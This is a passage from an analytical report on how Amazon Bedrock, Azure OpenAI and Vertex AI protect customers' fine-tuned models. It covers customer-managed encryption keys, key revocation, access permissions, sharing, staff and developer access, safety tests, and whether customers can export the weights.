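| RetireGrant | To end a grant it no longer needs |

A tuning job continues in the background after the staff submit it, so Bedrock creates a secondary grant that lets the job use the key. This grant covers at most DescribeKey, GenerateDataKey and Decrypt, which means the job cannot give anyone else permission to use the key. Bedrock also creates secondary grants when it copies a model or sets up reserved capacity, and it retires each grant as soon as the operation finishes.

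The primary grant lasts until the customer deletes the model. Short-lived secondary grants limit what an attacker could do with permissions stolen from a single job, but the primary grant lets Bedrock unwrap the data key at any hour without approval from the retailer's staff. The retailer could hardly run a service that answers shoppers at night if its staff had to approve each use of the key.

For Nova models imported from SageMaker, AWS also lists on-demand inference as a use of secondary grants. Bedrock therefore uses the customer's key when serving such a model as well as when storing it. AWS does not list this use for models tuned in Bedrock, although customers can run some of those on demand too.

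### How Bedrock checks that a caller may use the key

Suppose the retailer has one AWS role for the staff who tune models and another for the shop's software. The retailer attaches a policy to its key that lists what each role may do. Under the policies AWS recommends, the tuning role needs Decrypt, GenerateDataKey, DescribeKey and CreateGrant, while the software's role needs only Decrypt.

It may seem odd that the shop's software needs Decrypt at all, since it sends questions and receives answers but never handles the weights. The reason is a test that Bedrock applies to callers:

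1. When someone creates the model, Bedrock uses GenerateDataKey to produce a piece of ciphertext (encrypted data) with the customer's key, and stores it beside the model.
2. When a role tries to use the model, Bedrock tries to decrypt the ciphertext with that role's permissions.
3. If decryption works, the role has access to the key and passes the test. If it fails, the role does not pass, even though Bedrock's own grant could unwrap the data key.

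The key policy therefore works as a second list of permitted users, on top of AWS's ordinary permissions. If an administrator mistakenly lets a contractor call every model in the account, the contractor still fails the test for this one. The ciphertext is presumably a wrapped data key, since GenerateDataKey produces one. AWS doesn't say whether the same data key encrypts the weights, or how often Bedrock repeats the test.

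AWS also recommends a condition called "kms:ViaService", which lets the retailer's roles use the key only through Bedrock. If a thief had copied the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, and had also stolen a retailer employee's password, this condition would prevent the thief from unwrapping the data key by calling the key service directly. Copying an encrypted model to another account also requires permission on its key.

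Using a customer-managed key also creates a log of requests to the key service. AWS's example log entry, from May 2024, shows which role started a copying job, when Bedrock created the grant, and which operations the grant allowed. The retailer can use such entries to spot access at an unexpected time. The log covers only these requests, so it can't show what happened to the weights after Bedrock decrypted them.

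### Azure's old and new key guides

Microsoft's most detailed account of keys for tuned OpenAI models is old. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* dates from about 2024, before Azure OpenAI became part of Microsoft Foundry. It covers training data and tuned models by name, and confirms Packt's account that Microsoft keeps tuned models in Azure Storage. In June 2026, Microsoft had a newer guide for Foundry as a whole, which differs in several ways:

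| Question | Microsoft, about 2024 | Microsoft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the customer keep its key? | Key Vault | Key Vault or Managed HSM, a service built on dedicated key-storage hardware |
| Which stored data does the key cover? | Training data and tuned models | Project artifacts, uploaded files and evaluation data; tuned models not named |
| Which regions? | The key vault must be in the resource's region | The same rule, but only some regions offer the option |
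| Can the customer return to Microsoft's keys? | Yes | Not for projects |
| Does rotation re-encrypt stored data? | No | Not stated |
| What does revocation do? | Blocks new tuning and deployment, but existing deployments keep running | Makes encrypted data inaccessible until the customer restores the key |

Only the older guide explicitly mentions tuned models, but "project artifacts" in the newer one may well include them. Microsoft's October 2025 privacy terms offer customer-managed keys for data stored by features such as fine-tuning, though some preview features may not support them. Customers can therefore probably still protect a tuned OpenAI model with their own key. Microsoft attributes the regional limit to a shortage of capacity in Azure AI Search, another service that Foundry uses, not to fine-tuning.

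To set up a key under the older guide, the retailer gives its Azure OpenAI resource permission to get the key's details, wrap data keys and unwrap them. The resource acts through a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for software. If the retailer turns this identity off, Azure loses access to the key, and any feature that depends on the encrypted data stops working. Moving the subscription to another company directory can have the same effect. Microsoft requires customers to turn on protection against permanent deletion of keys.

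Many companies rotate their keys on a schedule, replacing each key with a new version. On Azure, the customer creates the new version and points the resource to it, but Microsoft says this does not re-encrypt the stored data. Envelope encryption makes that unnecessary, because the host can wrap the same data key with the new master key. Rotation therefore helps if someone has stolen an old master key and not yet used it, but not if they already have the data key, since the weights remain encrypted with that key. Microsoft does not describe the rewrapping, so a customer would be unwise to delete the old version soon after a rotation.

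Microsoft states in its privacy terms that tuned models are "encrypted at rest (when not deployed for inferencing)". The exception in brackets could mean only that a server holds readable weights in memory while it answers requests, as any server must. The more literal reading is that Azure also keeps an unencrypted file in storage while the model is deployed. In the same terms, Microsoft promises baseline encryption with its own keys for all stored data, which counts against the literal reading. But Azure might still keep a working copy that the customer's own key does not protect.

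### Vertex AI's support for customer-managed keys in 2026

Google's documents conflict on whether customers can use their own key when they tune Gemini. Google Cloud's July 2026 tuning guide shows an optional field for a customer's key in a Gemini tuning request. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for tuning jobs as of October 2026, if the customer fills in the field, Google uses that key to encrypt everything the job creates. The field applies to tuning jobs in general, which include supervised tuning, reinforcement tuning, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and tuning of Google's Veo video models. Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* also includes sample code that sets a customer's key for a Gemini 2.0 Flash job.

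Yet Google's October 2026 guide to customer-managed keys lists support in the tuning process for only three kinds of model: BERT, T5 and image generation on graphics processors. It doesn't include Gemini, and it excludes tuning on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google Cloud also warns that generative AI features don't support all of the wider platform's security controls.

The short list is probably out of date, because BERT and T5 date from 2018 and 2019, and Google would have little reason to put a key field in its Gemini guide if no Gemini job could use it. The exclusion of TPUs is harder to dismiss, because Google trains Gemini on them. Customers can't avoid the exclusion by asking for graphics processors, since they don't choose the chip in a Gemini tuning request. On balance, Google very likely accepts customers' keys for some Gemini tuning, but a customer that must have its own key should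 confirm this for its model before uploading anything.

As of October 2026, Google Cloud's table of security controls for each model includes tuning entries for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, and for two embedding services (which turn text or images into lists of numbers). It has none for newer models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. This suggests that customers can tune at least three older Gemini models besides 3.5 Flash.

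A customer that uses its own key also has less choice of location. The key must be in the same region as the training, and Google does not allow multi-region or "global" keys for this purpose. One of Google's sample commands for tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash starts the job in the global location. To use its own key, the retailer would have to change that command to a specific region, such as "us-central1" in Iowa, which appears in Google's other samples.

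In December 2025, Google Cloud stated that it stores the tuned model in the job's region but may move the computation to other regions in the United States or the European Union. Google does not explain how this works when a customer's key must be in the same region as the computation. Jobs that use such a key may stay in their original region, or Google may decrypt the data in one region and process it in another.

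Google's software also needs permission to use the key, so the customer gives the Encrypter/Decrypter role to a service agent, an account through which Google's platform runs the customer's jobs. Google recommends keeping the key in a separate project from the models, so that the people who run the assistant don't also control its key.

### A key revoked at noon

Suppose the retailer has a tuned model on each platform, all protected by the retailer's own keys, and its security team revokes those keys while shoppers are chatting with the assistants. The servers already have the weights in memory and do not need the keys to compute the next answer. An assistant therefore stops only if the host detects the change and acts on it, or if the server has to load the weights again.

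| | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the host say happens? | Bedrock can no longer access the model | If the customer disables the key, Google undeploys the model automatically | Existing deployments keep answering until the customer deletes them |
| How soon does the model stop? | Not stated | Not stated | It doesn't, until the customer deletes the deployment |
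| How old is the statement? | Undated | October 2026 | About 2024 |

On Azure, shoppers would still be getting answers at one o'clock. The retailer could not tune another model or deploy the existing one again, but its current deployment would continue until someone deleted it. Microsoft's June 2026 guide does not mention deployed models. Its rule that encrypted data becomes inaccessible is compatible with the older statement, since the rule can apply to the stored file while a server keeps running.

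Microsoft sets no time limit on such a deployment, so it may run for months, and servers fail or need replacing in that time. If the model does keep running, Azure must be able to reload the weights without requesting the customer's key again. It might do this by keeping the data key or by keeping a working copy of the weights under Microsoft's own encryption, though Microsoft confirms neither. The second would explain the exception for deployed models in the privacy terms.

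On Bedrock, the result may depend on whether the security team revokes the grant or changes the key policy, the two ways AWS offers to withdraw access. If the team revokes only the primary grant, Bedrock can't unwrap the data key the next time it loads the model. But the shop's software still has Decrypt under the key policy, so it would pass the ciphertext test, and a reserved machine might keep answering from memory. If the team instead removes the software's Decrypt permission, the software should fail Bedrock's next test. Disabling the key blocks both routes and is the most likely of these steps to stop the assistant quickly. Changes to a key policy can take a short time to reach all of AWS's key service, so if the model does stop, it might stop slightly after noon.

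AWS says Bedrock "won't be able to access" the model, which suggests that requests fail without the key, but it doesn't say what happens to weights already in memory. The outcome is less clear for reserved capacity than for on-demand service, because AWS mentions the key only in describing how Bedrock sets up the reserved machines. A Nova model imported from SageMaker and run on demand uses the key while in service, so it should stop sooner, unless Bedrock has cached what it needs.

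Google has the clearest rule. It says that a customer's key encrypts the model files behind an endpoint but not data in memory, and that Google removes the model from service if the customer disables the key. Google states this for endpoints in general and doesn't mention tuned Gemini models separately. If Google still runs adapters as it did in 2023, removing the model from service would disconnect the retailer's endpoint from its adapter, and the shared Gemini base model would keep serving other customers.

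In an emergency, the retailer should also delete the deployment or undeploy the model rather than rely on the key alone. It should then send a test question to check that the assistant no longer answers.

### What a customer-managed key protects against

Ordinary encryption with the host's own key already protects the files if a disk is stolen or a storage bucket is left open by mistake. Whoever takes them gets only E(D, F) and E(M, D), and can read neither. If Amazon's software handed one retailer's file to a rival in the same model deployment account, the rival couldn't read it either.

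A customer-managed key lets the retailer stop its own staff and software from using the model, see when the host uses the key, and withdraw the host's permission if the retailer leaves the platform or no longer trusts the host. It also makes some attacks harder. An attacker who gains control of AWS's permission system needs nothing from the retailer if the key is AWS-owned, but with a customer-managed key must also use the grant or one of the retailer's roles. Either may leave an entry in a log that the retailer can read.

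None of these measures prevents the host from reading the weights. A processor needs the actual values of the weights to answer a shopper's question, and E(D, F) is apparently random data, so the host's software has to obtain D and decrypt F first. An attacker who controls the serving machine, or an employee of the host with enough access to it, could then copy the decrypted weights from memory without breaking the encryption. The log would show only that the platform had loaded the model, which is a routine event.

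Keeping the master key outside Google does not change this, since Google's servers still need the readable weights. The retailer can refuse future requests to unwrap the data key, but it can't control what happens after it approves one. Confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor, could limit the host's access. None of the three hosts mentions it in its guides to encryption keys for tuned models.

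The customer's key protects the customer more than it protects the developer. When a tuned model is an adapter, the key covers only the adapter, and the host protects the much more valuable base model separately. A thief who wants GPT-4.1 would have no reason to attack the retailer's key. When the tuned model is a full-size copy, as with a fully fine-tuned Nova model, the customer's key does protect a complete set of the developer's weights. The retailer still can't use its key to read them, because the encrypted file is in storage that Amazon controls.

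Encryption also doesn't control what appears in a model's answers. AWS warns that a tuned model can repeat parts of its training data, and advises customers to remove confidential material before training. If the retailer's sample conversations include a shopper's home address, the assistant might repeat it to another shopper, even if every stored file is encrypted.

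## Who can use, inspect, share or block a tuned model

Access to a tuned model depends on encryption keys, the ordinary permissions in the customer's cloud account, and the host's separate rules for its own staff and the model's developer. These control who can send requests to the model, manage it (train, deploy, copy, share or delete it), read its weight files, or stop its use. Nobody needs all four powers; the retailer's shop software, for example, only sends requests. An administrator who can delete the assistant still can't open its weights.

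| Power | Customer's users | Customer's administrators | Cloud host's staff | Developer, if a separate company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests | Yes, with permission | Yes, or they can give themselves permission | Not for the host's own purposes, though Microsoft tests tuned models for safety | No |
| Manage the model | Only if their role allows it | Yes | The host's systems do this on the customer's orders | No |
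| Read the weight files | No | Not through the documented steps on Bedrock or Azure | With a logged reason at Google in 2023; the AWS and Microsoft rules discussed below don't mention stored weights | No on Bedrock, by implication; Microsoft's terms are less direct |
| Stop its use | Only if their role allows it | Yes | Yes, for breaches of the rules or a failed safety test | Indirectly, through its terms |

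The last column applies to cases such as OpenAI's models on Azure, but not to Nova or Gemini.

### Permissions on Bedrock

As of July 2026, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* listed separate actions for training, deploying, copying and deleting a custom model, so the retailer can assign each task to a different role. GetCustomModel fetches a model's details, but none of the listed custom-model actions downloads the weights.

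An employee who starts a training job needs permission to create the job and to pass Bedrock the service role the job will use. The sample role in AWS's *Model customization access and security* can write only to an output bucket. The retailer can also restrict the role to jobs from its own account. This guards against the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted service, here Bedrock, to use the retailer's role for a job the retailer never approved.

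A role needs the InvokeModel action to send requests to a tuned model. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, a security guide last updated in November 2025, shows how to use one role for training and another for requests. According to the guide, customers typically encrypt the training data and the tuned model with different keys, so that access to one doesn't give access to the other.

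A company with many AWS accounts can set rules that override the permissions inside each account. The same guide has two sample rules for model use. The first blocks requests to everything except Amazon's and Anthropic's base models. It would probably block the retailer's assistant by accident, because a tuned Nova model has its own identifier, which isn't on the permitted list. The second blocks Anthropic's base models by name, but it would probably not block a tuned Claude 3 Haiku, which also has its own identifier. An administrator who wants to allow or forbid tuned models should name them explicitly.

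AWS also has a newer set of permissions for Mantle, the software that runs models on Bedrock. The set has separate permissions for fine-tuning, importing custom weights, deleting a customised model and sending requests. An administrator can also limit a role to sending requests to one named model.

### An over-broad role

Suppose the retailer hires a contractor to check the assistant's answers. An administrator gives the contractor AmazonBedrockFullAccess, a ready-made policy that, according to AWS, allows every Bedrock action on every Bedrock resource. The contractor only needs to ask the assistant questions, but can now delete it, deploy other models at the retailer's expense, or change the filters on the assistant's answers. Prowler, a security tool, reports a high-severity finding when this policy is attached to an ordinary role (*IAM role does not have AmazonBedrockFullAccess managed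 policy attached*).

The AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess policy lets its holder create and delete resources and send requests to any model, despite its name. AmazonBedrockMantleInferenceAccess, which AWS added in December 2025, is a better fit because its holder can do little more than view projects and send requests.

A customer-managed key would limit the damage. The full-access policy lets the contractor look up the details of encryption keys but not decrypt with them. If the key's own policy doesn't list the contractor's role, the contractor should fail Bedrock's ciphertext test and be unable to use or copy the model. The key would probably not prevent deletion, because deleting a file doesn't require decrypting it.

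### Permissions on Azure and Vertex AI

On Azure, an employee needs the Foundry Owner role, or another role with permission to write deployments, to deploy a tuned model. Microsoft recently renamed Azure AI Owner to Foundry Owner, so both names may appear in a customer's settings.

Sending requests can be much easier. Microsoft's sample code for using a tuned model identifies the caller by an API key, which is a password for software and is unrelated to the encryption keys discussed earlier. Anyone who copies the API key from the retailer's software can send requests, whatever their role. The retailer therefore has to protect the API key as well as its list of roles.

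For Vertex AI, Google described two controls on the endpoint in 2023. The customer decides which accounts have permission to call it, and can set a network boundary around it so that requests from outside fail even if the caller has permission. Google did not yet support this boundary for training.

### Sharing and copying on Bedrock

A tuned Bedrock model is at first available only in the account and Region where the customer created it. The retailer might train its assistant in a research account and want to run it in the account that serves the shop. AWS's *Share a model for another account to use* sets out the procedure:

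1. The retailer puts both accounts in the same AWS organisation, a group of accounts under common management, and turns on resource sharing.
2. An administrator in the research account shares the model with the shop's account.
3. An administrator in the shop's account accepts it.
4. The shop's account copies the model to the Region where it will run.

The recipient of a shared model can't use it until they have finished copying it, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*. Sharing alone apparently doesn't create a new file. AWS's *View information about shared models* says the console shows a shared model in a separate list until the recipient copies it.

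AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to share models* requires the role that shares the model to have permissions in both Bedrock and AWS Resource Access Manager, the service that handles sharing between accounts. AmazonBedrockFullAccess covers only the Bedrock permissions, so the contractor couldn't complete this procedure with that policy alone. The rule about organisations also stops the retailer from sharing its model with an unrelated company's account, unless that company accepts an invitation to join the retailer's organisation.

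If customer-managed keys protect both the original and the copy, the roles need these permissions, according to AWS:

| Role | On the original's key | On the copy's key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the copy job | Decrypt | Decrypt, GenerateDataKey, DescribeKey and CreateGrant |
| Only sends requests to the copy | None | Decrypt |

The copy job has to decrypt the original and then re-encrypt the result. A role that only uses the finished copy doesn't need the original's key. If the accounts differ, the research account must name the shop's account in its key policy, or the copy will fail.

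The retailer's original key doesn't control access to the finished copy. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* (2026) lists a customer-managed key for the copy as optional, so the shop's account can choose its own key or use AWS's. If the research account revokes its key, the original becomes unavailable, but the shop's copy should keep working. The research account can also withdraw the share, as AWS's *Update access to a shared model* explains. But the copy is a separate model with its own encryption, so it is safest to assume it survives until someone in the shop's account deletes it.

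AWS lets a customer's administrator restrict a role's copy jobs to certain Regions. A European retailer, for example, could allow copies only to Frankfurt and Dublin.

### Equivalents on Azure and Vertex AI

An Azure customer can deploy a tuned model directly into another region, subscription or tenant, without a separate sharing step. To deploy from one tenant to another, an employee needs the Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor role on both resources and a separate access token for each tenant. The destination region must support fine-tuning, and Microsoft offers deployment across regions only through code, not its web portal.

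Azure therefore lets unrelated companies share the use of a tuned model, which Bedrock prevents. Such companies normally have separate Azure tenants, but one can run the other's tuned model if a single account has the right role in both tenants. Neither company receives the weights, but an administrator who gives an outsider the contributor role may also be letting them use the model.

Google's 2023 white paper gives no procedure for moving an adapter between two customers' projects, but it is too old to show whether Vertex AI has one now.

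| Action | Does it create another stored copy? |
|---|---|
| Sharing a Bedrock model with another account | Apparently not |
| Copying a Bedrock model to a Region | Yes |
| Deploying an Azure model in another region, subscription or tenant | Not stated |
| Using Global Standard on Azure | Sometimes, temporarily |
| Deploying an adapter on Vertex AI, July 2023 | Yes, in the serving bucket |

### What the developer can reach

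AWS has said that model developers can't access the model deployment accounts. It was answering a question about prompts and outputs and didn't mention weights, but the statement implies that developers can't open the tuned weights stored in those accounts either.

In its October 2025 privacy terms, Microsoft promises not to make a customer's prompts, outputs, embeddings or training data available to OpenAI, but this list does not include tuned weights. Microsoft separately promises that fine-tuned models are "available exclusively for your use", which rules out OpenAI running the retailer's assistant for itself. It is less clear whether this also forbids OpenAI to examine the files, for example to study how customers change its models.

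Microsoft runs the models on its own servers, so OpenAI has no obvious way to get customers' tuned weights and most likely can't read them. A customer who needs certainty should ask Microsoft to put this in the contract. This matters to the retailer even though OpenAI already owns the base model, because with the adapter OpenAI could run the retailer's assistant privately and try to extract the customer conversations used to train it.

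A developer can still influence how the host treats its models. AWS's *Data retention* says some developers require human review of prompts and outputs as a condition of access to their models. AWS does the review itself and doesn't pass the content to the developer. In October 2026 this requirement applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, neither of which was on AWS's July list of tunable models. Customers can still choose an old setting, "provider_data_share", that lets AWS share their content with developers, but AWS says it doesn't currently do so.

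None of this separates one company from another when the host also developed the model. Amazon is the "model provider" for Nova, so a literal reading of AWS's rule would keep Nova's developers out of the accounts that hold customers' tuned versions. Even then, both teams work for Amazon, and no outside firm would have reason to object if Amazon relaxed the rule. AWS promises to use fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning, but that promise doesn't cover the resulting weights. Google promised in 2023 that customers would have sole access to use their adapters, which limits what Google itself may do with them. Customers who tune Nova or Gemini depend on the same staff rules for protection from both the developer and the host.

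### What the cloud host's staff can reach

AWS makes the most ambitious claim, that it built Mantle with no technical means for its staff to reach customer data. Mantle's lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, describes the system in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which AWS published in December 2025. AWS leaves out the tools that engineers normally use to log in to a server, such as remote command lines and serial consoles. Staff manage the machines through automated systems, and a software update must carry a valid signature before it can run.

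The machines that handle weights and prompts also use attestation. A security chip measures the software on each machine and signs the result, so another system can check that the machine is running approved code.

AWS gives prompts and completions as its examples of customer data and doesn't mention tuned weights. But if nobody can log in to a serving machine, nobody can copy the decrypted weights from its memory that way, which would remove much of the risk that encryption leaves. The people who approve and sign software then matter more, because approved code can read whatever is on the machine.

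Mantle runs finished models, so its design does not clearly protect weights during training or in storage. In those cases, AWS describes a general rule for all its services that lets staff reach only the systems they need for a task, and only for as long as they need them. This limits staff access but does not eliminate it, and AWS also logs access to systems that store customer data and monitors it for unusual activity.

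By August 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* had extended the claim, stating that all Bedrock models run on Mantle and so benefit from the design. This presumably includes tuned models. In October, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* added exceptions. AWS may store and review images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and its staff may read flagged conversations with the two Claude Fable models. AWS's older statement that no human has access to inputs and outputs is therefore out of date, but the exceptions don't cover model weights.

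Google's 2023 rule is weaker but covers the weights more directly. Google staff could enter a customer's tenant project only with a valid business reason, such as a system outage or a request for help with debugging. The tenant project held the customer's adapter, so the rule applied to the weight files as well as to prompts. Google logged each access request through its Access Transparency service and required more than one person to authorise many administrative tasks. But for adapters stored in the serving system, it planned to offer those logs only at the feature's full release.

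Microsoft has published detailed controls on staff access to customers' conversations with models. When its abuse-monitoring system flags a customer's prompts and outputs, authorised employees may read them. They look up individual requests by number from specially secured computers, after a manager approves temporary access. Reviewers for deployments in the European Economic Area are located there. Customers can apply to have human review turned off. A reviewer might see the retailer's assistant repeat part of its training data, but nothing in the procedure gives the reviewer access to the assistant's weights. The procedure doesn't specify what other Microsoft engineers can access.

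These are the companies' own descriptions of their controls. AWS writes in the Mantle post that it audits access to customer data, but it doesn't name an outside auditor or offer customers a way to check the attestation results. Google's white paper cites no outside audit either. In its privacy terms, Microsoft refers customers to Azure's general compliance programme but doesn't cite an audit of staff access to tuned weights. An audit report on the wider cloud may not cover the storage and machines that hold tuned models, so a customer that requests a report from any of the three should check whether it does.

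### Safety tests and suspension

Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer requests that the base model would refuse. Azure therefore tests a tuned model for potentially harmful responses, using Microsoft's own risk and safety measures, and marks it deployable or not deployable. A retailer could pay to train a model and then be unable to deploy it. Microsoft added the test to its privacy terms in September 2024.

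According to the terms, Azure logs only the verdict. Microsoft keeps no record of the model's test answers, which protects the customer's privacy but may make it hard to find out which answers caused a failure. The retailer would have to look for the problem in its own training examples and try again.

After a tuned model passes, Azure still filters its prompts and answers for harmful content, as it does for base models. If Microsoft detects severe or repeated abuse, it can slow the customer's access or suspend the account.

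AWS enforces its abuse rules while a model is in use, not before it is deployed. Automated systems look for breaches of AWS's terms or the model developer's, and AWS may then email the customer to ask for an explanation. If the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock. The retailer should make sure someone reads the email sent to its AWS account, because it could lose its assistant if a message goes unanswered. Because AWS enforces developers' terms on their behalf, a developer such as Anthropic can have a customer's tuned model blocked without being able to access it.

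Google's 2023 white paper describes training an adapter and then deploying it to an endpoint, with no mention of a safety test in between. The paper predates Gemini, and Google may have added a test since.

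## Whether customers can take the weights away

To move its assistant to another cloud or to its own servers, the retailer would need to export the tuned weights, meaning have the files sent to a place where it can read or download them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft document no way to do this for a closed model.

As of May 2026, AWS's service terms also bar customers from extracting or deriving any model, model parameters or model weights from its AI services. These include Bedrock, the Nova and Titan models, and Nova Forge, a programme for deeper training of Nova. An engineer at the retailer who found a way to copy the weights would therefore break the contract by using it.

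The only evidence for Gemini and Azure OpenAI is that their tuning guides don't describe a way to export the weights. This is weaker than a ban, because Google or Microsoft could add an export function at any time. They may also forbid extraction, but such a clause would normally be in the contract, where customers can check for it.

| Model and service | What the customer receives | What prevents export |
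|---|---|---|
| Closed models on Bedrock | A model identifier and training metrics | A ban in AWS's terms, and no export function |
| Nova on SageMaker or Nova Forge | A file with the address of the weights | A ban in AWS's terms, and storage that Amazon controls |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | Names of the model and its endpoints | No export function in the tuning guide |
| OpenAI models on Azure | A model name and a file of training results | No export function in the documented steps |
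| Open-weight models on Vertex AI | The weight files, in the customer's own storage | Nothing |

### Google's "Export last checkpoint only"

Despite its name, this setting only switches off intermediate checkpoints. Google Cloud documents it as a true-or-false value in the tuning request, with no field for a destination.

A Gemini tuning request includes addresses in the customer's own storage where Google reads the training and validation examples and writes the scores from an optional evaluation of the tuned model. None of these addresses is a destination for weights. Leaving the setting off gives the customer more endpoints to choose from, but no weight files.

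### Exclusive use without possession

AWS promises customers "exclusive use" of models they customise on Bedrock and of Nova models they train through SageMaker training jobs, Nova Forge or HyperPod (its service for large training clusters). The promise keeps everyone else from using a customer's model, but it doesn't oblige AWS to hand over the files.

The contract divides the rights this way because the weights combine the retailer's examples with Amazon's Nova model. In a full-size copy, nobody can separate the two, so letting the retailer take the file would also let it take Nova. But under AWS's terms, a model's output is the customer's own content, so the retailer can keep everything the assistant writes.

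AWS's extraction ban has no exception for adapters. A customer could argue that an adapter trained on its own data isn't an underlying component of AWS's service, but winning would gain the customer little, since the adapter doesn't work without the base model.

AWS's terms are clearer than its technical guides about who else can access the weights. AWS states in the terms that outside developers cannot access a customised Bedrock model, which would have kept Anthropic out of a tuned Claude 3 Haiku. AWS also promises not to access or use customised models except to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. That promise matters most for Nova, because Amazon both develops and hosts it.

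Microsoft promises that tuned models are exclusively for the customer's use, and Google promised in 2023 that customers would have sole access to their adapters. Both promises cover who may use a model, but neither includes delivery of the files.

A customer can also be legally responsible for changes to a model it cannot inspect. AWS defends customers against claims that the output of certain models, including Nova, infringes intellectual property, except claims that would not have arisen without the customer's fine-tuning. If the retailer's assistant reproduces a copyrighted text only because it was fine-tuned, the retailer has to defend itself.

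### Where SageMaker puts a tuned Nova model

Customers can train Nova more deeply than the other closed models discussed here. AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) announced continued pre-training, which trains a model further on large amounts of text, as well as fine-tuning. If the training changes all the weights, the result is a full-size copy of a closed model, made to a customer's order. SageMaker handles it as follows:

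1. The retailer's staff choose a training recipe and name an output location in the retailer's own storage.
2. SageMaker trains the model on machines that it manages.
3. It saves the new weights in a separate bucket, whose name begins with "customer-escrow" and the retailer's account number.
4. It puts a compressed file called output.tar.gz in the retailer's output location. The file contains a manifest, a short text file with the address of the weights.

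The compressed file therefore contains an address rather than the model itself. The retailer can use that address to start an evaluation, another round of training or an import into Bedrock. AWS says it uses escrow buckets because Nova's weights are proprietary.

The account number in the bucket's name identifies the customer, but Amazon controls the bucket. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* calls it "service-managed", and a guide from August 2026 calls it "Amazon-owned". Customers have to contact support to delete their files, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs*. Amazon holds the weights and also developed the base model, so it is not the neutral third party that "escrow" usually implies.

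Customers have gained some control over the bucket's encryption. In 2025, SageMaker encrypted the files only with keys that it managed. By August 2026, customers could supply their own key, but they had to use the same key for further training or for an import into Bedrock. Supplying a key still does not let the retailer take the file away.

AWS also prevents customers from logging in to the training machine through SSH, the usual way to open a command line on a remote computer. It blocks warm pools too, which keep a machine running between jobs. In *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models*, AWS attributes both restrictions to "security controls" without giving details. It probably bans SSH because the machine holds readable Nova weights during training, and anyone with a command line might copy them.

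The ban makes work harder for honest customers, because engineers often log in to check how much memory a job uses or whether its training steps are working. AWS mentions both uses in its list of limitations. As of January 2026, Nova customers could follow training metrics only through one tool, TensorBoard, and couldn't merge several adapters with the base model.

To import a model into Bedrock, the customer only has to identify it. According to AWS's *CreateCustomModel*, the customer can give the bucket's address or, preferably, a SageMaker model package, which is a catalogue entry for the trained model. The weights therefore go from one Amazon service to another without the customer handling them.

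AWS's documents conflict on how customers can run an imported model. The June 2026 version of *CreateCustomModel* requires provisioned throughput (reserved capacity) and rules out on-demand use, but the encryption guide mentions on-demand use of imported Nova models. Customers need to know which is correct before they budget, because reserved capacity costs money even when the model is idle.

### Nova Forge and early checkpoints

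Nova Forge, which AWS launched in December 2025, lets customers start from an unfinished version of Nova. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, they can use checkpoints from every phase of the model's development. Customers can mix their own data with data Amazon selected, so the model learns a new subject without losing general skills such as reasoning.

Starting early helps because a model learns new subjects more easily during pre-training than later. A company with a large archive of technical documents might begin from a pre-training checkpoint, while the retailer, with a few thousand sample conversations, would do better to tune the finished model. Although Forge customers don't keep the weights, they can also use reinforcement learning with a grader that they keep and run on their own systems, such as a physics simulator.

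AWS calls this "open training", but the term refers to the stages at which customers can add their data, not to open weights. AWS's extraction ban covers Forge, and customers who train on HyperPod must first add a "Restricted Instance Group" to their cluster. According to ITPro's *Want to build your own frontier AI model?*, AWS's chief, Matt Garman, said at the launch that customers are meant to import the finished model, which Amazon calls a "Novella", into Bedrock and run it there.

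AWS's marketing gives a different impression. In December 2026, AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* promised Forge customers that their data and custom models "stay in your own AWS account". A custom model's catalogue entry, permissions and endpoint may well be in the customer's account while its weight files are in Amazon's bucket. The technical guides are better evidence of where the files are, because engineers follow them to find their checkpoints. But the marketing page is about three months newer, so the location may have changed since August.

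### Custom Nova models on SageMaker Inference

In February 2026, AWS began running fully fine-tuned Nova models on SageMaker Inference, which customers already used for open-weight models. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* says that customers had asked for the same capabilities with Nova.

The change gave customers more control over how a model runs. They now choose the type and number of machines, the longest text the model can handle and how many requests it processes at once. Nova Micro can run on fairly modest graphics servers, while Nova 2 Lite needs AWS's larger p5.48xlarge. AWS charges by the hour with no minimum commitment, so a customer can shut the model down overnight and stop paying.

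It is less clear whether the change affected where the weights are stored, but SageMaker most likely loads them from the escrow bucket. The bucket name in AWS's sample code, "your-bucket-name", could suggest that the customer now holds the files, but it is a placeholder. AWS's *Getting Started*, as of March 2026, tells customers to replace it with the output location of their training job, which AWS was still describing as Amazon-owned in August. If AWS let customers keep readable files in their own storage, anyone who had fully fine-tuned Nova could take a complete copy, and the escrow system would serve no purpose.

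When the retailer creates an endpoint, SageMaker takes 15 to 30 minutes to prepare a machine, download the weights and start Amazon's software for running Nova. AWS's sample code turns on network isolation, which stops that software from making outbound connections. The retailer chooses and pays for the machine, but SageMaker operates it.

### Open-weight models on the same platforms

Google lets customers export their tuned copies of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Google Cloud's *개방형 모델의 지도 및 증류 미세 조정*, the Korean version of its guide to tuning open models, covers Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as of August 2026. A tuning request for one of these models, unlike one for Gemini, includes an address in the customer's own storage. The job saves the final weights and up to 10 checkpoints there in safetensors, a common file format. The customer can then deploy the model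 outside Google's cloud.

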